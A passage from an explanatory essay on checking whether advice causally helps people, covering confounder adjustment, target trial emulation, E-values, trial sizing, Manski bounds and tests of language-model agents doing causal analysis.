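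Medical researchers go into much more detail. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* (Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2024) used Swedish records to study whether patients should take beta blockers after a heart attack if their hearts still pump normally. The protocol sets out who is eligible, the drugs and doses, the acceptable reasons for stopping, and the date follow-up starts. It defines stopping as a gap of at least 180 days between prescriptions. The outcome is death or another heart attack within five years.

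They also separate the effect of being prescribed a drug from the effect of taking it as directed. The same distinction applies to advice. If saving $200 a month raises the chance of repayment by 9 percentage points, but only a third of applicants follow a letter recommending it, the letter raises repayment by about 3 points. The lender needs the smaller figure to decide whether to send the letter, while an applicant who is sure to follow the advice needs the larger one.

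This check costs almost nothing and exposes advice that nobody could carry out or evaluate. It gives no evidence that the action works.

### Adjusting for common causes

The adviser can then draw a causal graph and use it to check whether they can estimate the effect from existing records. Limiting advice to causes of the outcome prevents gaming, but the adviser still has to find out the size and direction of the effect.

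Suppose a lender is thinking of recommending a course on managing debt. Its records cover 1,000 borrowers:

| | Took the course | Share who repaid | Did not take it | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind on bills | 400 | 60% | 100 | 50% |
| Not behind on bills | 100 | 95% | 400 | 85% |
| All borrowers | 500 | 67% | 500 | 78% |

Borrowers who took the course repaid less often, so a model that knew only who took it would lower its prediction for them. But in both groups, those who took the course did better. If being behind on bills led people to take the course and also made them less likely to repay, it is a confounder. The adjustment formula removes its influence:

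P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here X is the course, Y is repayment and Z is whether someone was behind on bills. The formula weights each group by its share of all borrowers, here a half, instead of its share of those who took the course:

with the course: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%
without it: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 85% = 67.5%

The course therefore raises repayment by 10 points, although the raw difference was −11 points.

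Now suppose the lender recorded the unpaid bills after the course, and people fell behind because of its high fee. Being behind is then an effect of the course. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the course lowers repayment by 11 points, as the raw figure shows, and adjusting for unpaid bills would hide this harm. The table is the same in both cases, so to choose between +10 and −11, the lender has to know when it recorded the bills and why people took the course.

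Adjustment also fails if the records omit a confounder or measure it badly. It also needs overlap, meaning each group must include both people who acted and people who did not. If everyone behind on bills had taken the course, the lender would have to guess the 50% in the table.

### Imitating a trial with old records

An analysis that adjusts for the right confounders can still suffer from immortal time bias, which arises when people have to avoid the outcome for some time before they count as treated. Suppose 5% of borrowers default each month, and a six-month course has no effect on default. Half the borrowers start the course, and the lender compares those who finish with everyone else. Anyone who defaults during the course never finishes, so every finisher has already gone six months without defaulting. A year after the course starts, 74% of the finishers have avoided default, compared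 with 43% of the others.

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins developed a method, target trial emulation, that guards against such mistakes. Researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as existing records allow. In the example, they would start counting when people begin the course, and compare everyone who began it with similar people who could have begun then but did not.

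In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 106 emulations with the real trials they imitated. The correlation between the emulations' estimates and the trials' was 0.58, and it rose to 0.83 among the 62 emulations that followed the trial's design most closely. On average, the emulations' estimates were neither too high nor too low. But the results matched on whether the treatment had a statistically significant effect in only half of the pairs.

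One successful emulation used Swedish records to address the same question as IDEAL, a trial of whether patients with kidney disease should start dialysis early. It found that the death rate with an early start was 0.96 to 0.97 times the rate with a late start, consistent with the trial. Conventional analyses that mishandled the timing found a higher death rate with an early start.

An attempt to reproduce MERINO, a trial of two antibiotics for resistant bloodstream infections, was much less useful. Earlier observational studies had suggested that piperacillin-tazobactam was effective. In the trial, 12.3% of the patients who received it died within 30 days, compared with 3.7% of those who received meropenem, an odds ratio of 3.69. *Emulating the MERINO randomised control trial using data from an observational cohort* (Evans, Harris and colleagues, 2022) started with 6,371 British patients,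 but only 121 met the criteria. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.31 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 4.26). Nearly half the patients who started on piperacillin-tazobactam later switched to meropenem, which may have hidden part of the difference.

The emulation's estimate was in the right direction, but a doctor could not have used it to choose a drug. The estimate was so imprecise that a standard test would not count it as conflicting with the trial's result. Agreement with a trial is therefore weak evidence that a small emulation is reliable.

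The review by Wang and colleagues has two further limits. The researchers already knew the trials' results when they emulated them, so some may have left failures unpublished. Matthews and colleagues avoided this problem by finishing their analysis before the beta-blocker trial reported. The review also excluded behavioural, financial and educational interventions, which are what a lender or college would recommend. Nearly all the pairs concerned drugs, and hospitals record the use and effects of drugs far more carefully than anyone records people's efforts to save money.

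### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No emulation can adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded. The adviser can, however, calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a hidden trait is a times as common among people who act as among those who do not, and multiplies the chance of the outcome by b. Without any effect of the action, it can create a risk ratio of at most

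ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, is the strength the trait would need if a and b were equal. Setting both to E and solving for an observed risk ratio RR above 1 gives

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

If people who act are twice as likely to have the outcome, the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. A trait 2.5 times as common among them would have to multiply the chance of the outcome by 6 to explain the whole association. A trait only twice as common could not explain all of it, however strongly it affected the outcome. If the confidence interval for the risk ratio started at 1.2, the E-value for that limit would be 1.69, so a trait 1.69 times as common among people who act could bring the limit down to 1 if it also multiplied the chance of the outcome by 1.69.

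The E-value is useful when the adviser has something to compare it with. In the debt example, 33% of those who took the course defaulted, compared with 22% of the others, which gives a risk ratio of 1.5 and an E-value of 2.37. Being behind on bills was four times as common among those who took the course, and it made default at least three times as likely. Both figures exceed the E-value, so a lender that had not recorded unpaid bills but knew roughly how they affect borrowers could see that they might account for the whole difference.

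Critics such as John Ioannidis object that researchers can report an E-value without thinking about any particular confounder. The formula uses only the risk ratio, so the result doesn't indicate which confounders exist. A low E-value can show that a finding is fragile, but a high one is not enough to make it safe. The records in Bareinboim and colleagues' invented drug example give an E-value of about 4, which looks reassuring even though the drug lowers survival overall. The E-value also does not account for errors in measurement or in the selection of cases.

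### Running a real trial

Randomisation deals with hidden confounders because chance decides who gets the advice. To compare two proportions p₁ and p₂ with the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people for 80% power, which means the trial will detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. Detecting the 2017 rise in aid applications among the New York students, from 37% to 43%, takes roughly 1,040 students per arm. The following year's rise from 38% to 50% would take only about 265, but a rise from 37% to 40% would take about 4,100.

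If half the participants in a trial ignore the advice, the average effect halves and the trial needs roughly four times as many people to detect it. Finding out who benefits most also takes a larger trial. Detecting a 6-point difference between the effects in two equal halves of the population takes about four times as many people as detecting a 6-point effect overall.

Lenders face another difficulty because they see repayments only from people who get loans. If a lender gave advice to a random half of its rejected applicants and then lent only to those who passed its model, the borrowers from the two halves might differ in ways unrelated to the advice. For a fair comparison, the lender would have to lend to a random sample from each half, including some people it expected to default.

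To compare two rules for choosing whom to help, it is better to let both choose from the whole population than to give each a random half. Potash shows that splitting the population biases the comparison, because a rule choosing 50 homes from half a city does not pick the same kind of homes as one choosing 100 from the whole city. In the simulated lead inspections, the split design gave the model an average advantage of 29.1 percentage points, when the true figure was 28.2. In the better design, the city sets aside the homes that both rules choose and inspects a random sample from the rest of each list. To measure the benefit of repairs, it would also have to randomise the repairs within each list.

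Even a good trial measures only the average effect of advice on the people who took part, and that effect may be different for other people or when many more people follow the same advice.

### Watching outcomes after release

Since a model's accuracy can rise while patients do worse, the adviser also needs to know how people would have fared without the advice.

The most reliable check is to withhold the advice from a small, randomly chosen group and compare outcomes. If a college sent reminders to 90% of its students, it could detect a rise in the outcome rate from 37% to 43% with about 5,100 students receiving reminders and 570 in the comparison group. An evenly divided trial would need fewer students in total, but more of them would miss out on reminders. If leaving anyone out permanently would be unfair, the college could start sending reminders to students in a random order and compare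 those already receiving them with those still waiting.

In the MERINO trial, comparing the two arms revealed a danger that the overall death rate gave little reason to suspect. Across both arms, 7.9% of patients died within 30 days, less than half the death rate in the British records. According to *An Update on Recent Clinical Trial Data in Bloodstream Infection*, harm was one of the reasons for stopping the trial early.

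The adviser should decide in advance how often to check the results and what result would justify stopping. Testing for a difference ten times as the data accumulate, each time at the 5% level, gives about a 19% chance of a false alarm if the advice has no effect. Monitoring cannot protect people harmed before the results arrive, and it works poorly when outcomes take years.

### Giving a range or no advice

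Sometimes the records do not identify an effect and nobody can run a trial. The economist Charles Manski showed how to calculate a range that contains the effect without assuming anything about confounders.

If the lender in the debt course example had never recorded unpaid bills, it would still know that half its borrowers took the course and that 67% of them repaid, compared with 78% of the others. If everyone had taken the course, the repayment rate would have been between 33.5%, if none of the others had repaid, and 83.5%, if all of them had. If nobody had taken it, the rate would have been between 39% and 89%. The course's effect on the repayment rate is therefore between −55.5 and +44.5 percentage points.

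Extra knowledge can narrow this range. Suppose the lender is confident that people who took the course would, on average, pay less reliably than the others if both groups took it, and also if neither did. Then the effect is at least −11 points. If the lender also knows that the course cannot harm anyone, the effect is between 0 and +44.5 points. Each range depends on its assumptions, and sampling error would widen it.

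A lender could reasonably mention a free, harmless course with an uncertain benefit. It should not tell people to pay a large fee for a course whose plausible effects include serious harm. Withholding advice can also hurt applicants, since the course might have helped and those who hear nothing may try something worse. The lender can at least tell them that it does not know which changes would improve their chances of repaying.

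### Fixed analysis plans for AI agents

Language models can do much of this work, but they make mistakes when they choose their own methods. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes oci-agent, which Netflix built, tested and released as free software. A person writes a plan naming the action, the outcome and the possible confounders. The language model then runs a standard program, checks whether the groups are comparable, and reviews the results in a separate role called the critic. The person can inspect and rerun every step.

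The Netflix team tested oci-agent on ten simulated datasets with known effects. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it recovered the true effect in nine. Given only the plan, a small sample and the location of the full data, the same model produced estimates unrelated to the true effects. In a larger test, the critic approved 192 of 231 estimates, and these were significantly more accurate than the 39 it rejected.

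They also used a famous study by the economist Robert LaLonde, in which a randomised trial found that job training raised yearly earnings by $1,794. When researchers replace the trial's control group with people from one of two national surveys, the training appears to lower earnings by $15,205 or $8,498, because the people surveyed are so different from the trainees. They disguised the data so that the model could not recall the published answer.

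With the survey that gave the smaller gap, oci-agent's typical error was 19% of the true effect, or about $340. With the other survey, it was 52%, or about $930, and the critic rejected the result in 19 of 20 runs because there was too little overlap. Letting the model write its own analysis code did not reliably keep the error smaller than the true effect.

The tool can therefore detect some comparisons that the data cannot support. But it assumes that the plan lists every important confounder, and the critic cannot find one that nobody measured. Netflix's own business example is also less conclusive than the tests, because nobody knows the true effect of the new kind of entertainment on subscriptions. oci-agent's estimate was a quarter of the one Sonnet produced unaided. The smaller figure is plausible because early users were unusual customers.

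### Who should choose the experiments?

An agent that can run experiments has to choose which ones. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, propose leaving that choice to an algorithm. In their system, A-CBO, a language model suggests several causal graphs, and the algorithm picks the question that best distinguishes them, such as whether D would change if someone set A. The model answers, and the algorithm updates the probability of each graph. If two graphs start out equally likely and predict different answers, the first answer moves them to 90% and 10% at the assumed error rate, and a second that favours the same graph moves them to about 99% and 1%.

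In the paper's own tests on short puzzles about correlations, A-CBO raised one model's F1 score from 34 to 93 out of 100. F1 combines the share of claimed relationships that are correct with the share of correct relationships that the model finds. However, the "experiments" are questions that the language model answers from the same text, not real interventions, so the system could become very confident in a mistake that the model makes repeatedly. In a harder test with up to 24 variables, the right answer was always "no". A-CBO's average accuracy was at most 86%, while a program that always said "no" would have scored 100%.

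Tests with simulated interventions give better evidence. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), from the company QpiAI, compared two language models with a script that looked for patterns in the data and then intervened on the variable with the most unresolved links. The script's F1 score for finding causal arrows was 42.7%, against 31.7% for the better language model and 23.6% for random guesses. About two thirds of the arrows the script proposed were correct, compared with about a third of the language models'. The script did better partly because it left doubtful arrows undecided.

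Those were older models. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a test by independent researchers and a statistician at the University of Southern California, GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right direct causes in all 15 simulated systems. A standard statistical script did so in 299 of 300 runs. Weaker agents failed mostly because they did not collect the right evidence, which accounted for 94.5% of errors across all models. Giving three of them a written five-step procedure got them to run controlled experiments, but their success rates still ranged from 40% to 87%.

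A fixed procedure is therefore a sensible safeguard for weaker models, though the best ones may not need it for problems this simple. The procedure also has to suit the question. Liu and colleagues asked for direct causes, so agents had to hold every other variable fixed. An adviser usually wants the total effect of an action and should let the other variables respond. An agent that used the benchmark's method on the lender's problem could wrongly report that a raise has no effect if the raise works entirely through savings.

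### Auditing the assumptions

An adviser who relies on published studies has to judge other people's assumptions. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system for auditing studies that compare how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed elsewhere. Such studies assume, for example, that both sets of places would have followed the same trend without the policy. ARGUS uses a language model to look for evidence on eleven points of this kind and rates the risk on each as low, medium or high. If it finds no relevant passage, it gives no rating.

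A team from the Autonomous University of Madrid and the Spanish National Research Council tested ARGUS by planting eleven flaws in a short invented study. ARGUS caught eight, and a keyword search caught two. ARGUS gave no rating for the other three, where the researchers had deleted the evidence. A simpler version, which showed the model the whole study and asked about each point separately, caught all eleven.

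ARGUS had more trouble with real papers. Across 26 economics papers, it gave no rating on about 40% of the points. In five papers that two people had also assessed, eight of its 33 ratings matched theirs, and the other 25 were harsher. Rating everything "medium" would have matched 26. On 21 of the 22 points it left unrated, at least one of the two people had found evidence in the paper.

ARGUS could still help an expert decide where to look, but its ratings are too harsh to use for accepting or rejecting studies. It also assesses only whether a paper reports suitable evidence for its assumptions, which can be false even when the paper supports them well.

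### How much checking is enough?

How much checking advice needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose some advice would go to 10,000 people a year for ten years. The adviser thinks there is an 80% chance that it makes each person better off by 1 unit and a 20% chance that it makes each person worse off by 3. Assume that outcomes appear within a year and that any comparison group is enough to establish whether the advice helps or harms.

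| Plan | Expected total gain | Total loss if the advice is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Advise everyone, with no comparison group | 20,000 | 300,000 |
| Advise 90% in the first year, then everyone or nobody | 73,800 | 27,000 |
| Advise 1,040 people in a trial, then everyone or nobody | 72,200 | 3,100 |

Having a comparison group matters far more here than whether the adviser waits for a trial. Releasing advice immediately does slightly better on average than waiting, but it exposes nearly nine times as many people to possible harm. That may be acceptable for a text message, which a college can stop sending. It is much harder to justify for a drug, or for advice to leave a job, because stopping the advice does not restore what people have lost.

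Slow outcomes make the choice harder. If results took five years, the expected gain would be about 49,000 with immediate release and 40,000 with a trial, so waiting would give up more of the gain. But the possible loss from immediate release would rise to 135,000. For a two-year degree whose effect on earnings takes even longer to appear, a careful emulation of a trial using old records may be the only way to get evidence in time to help today's applicants.
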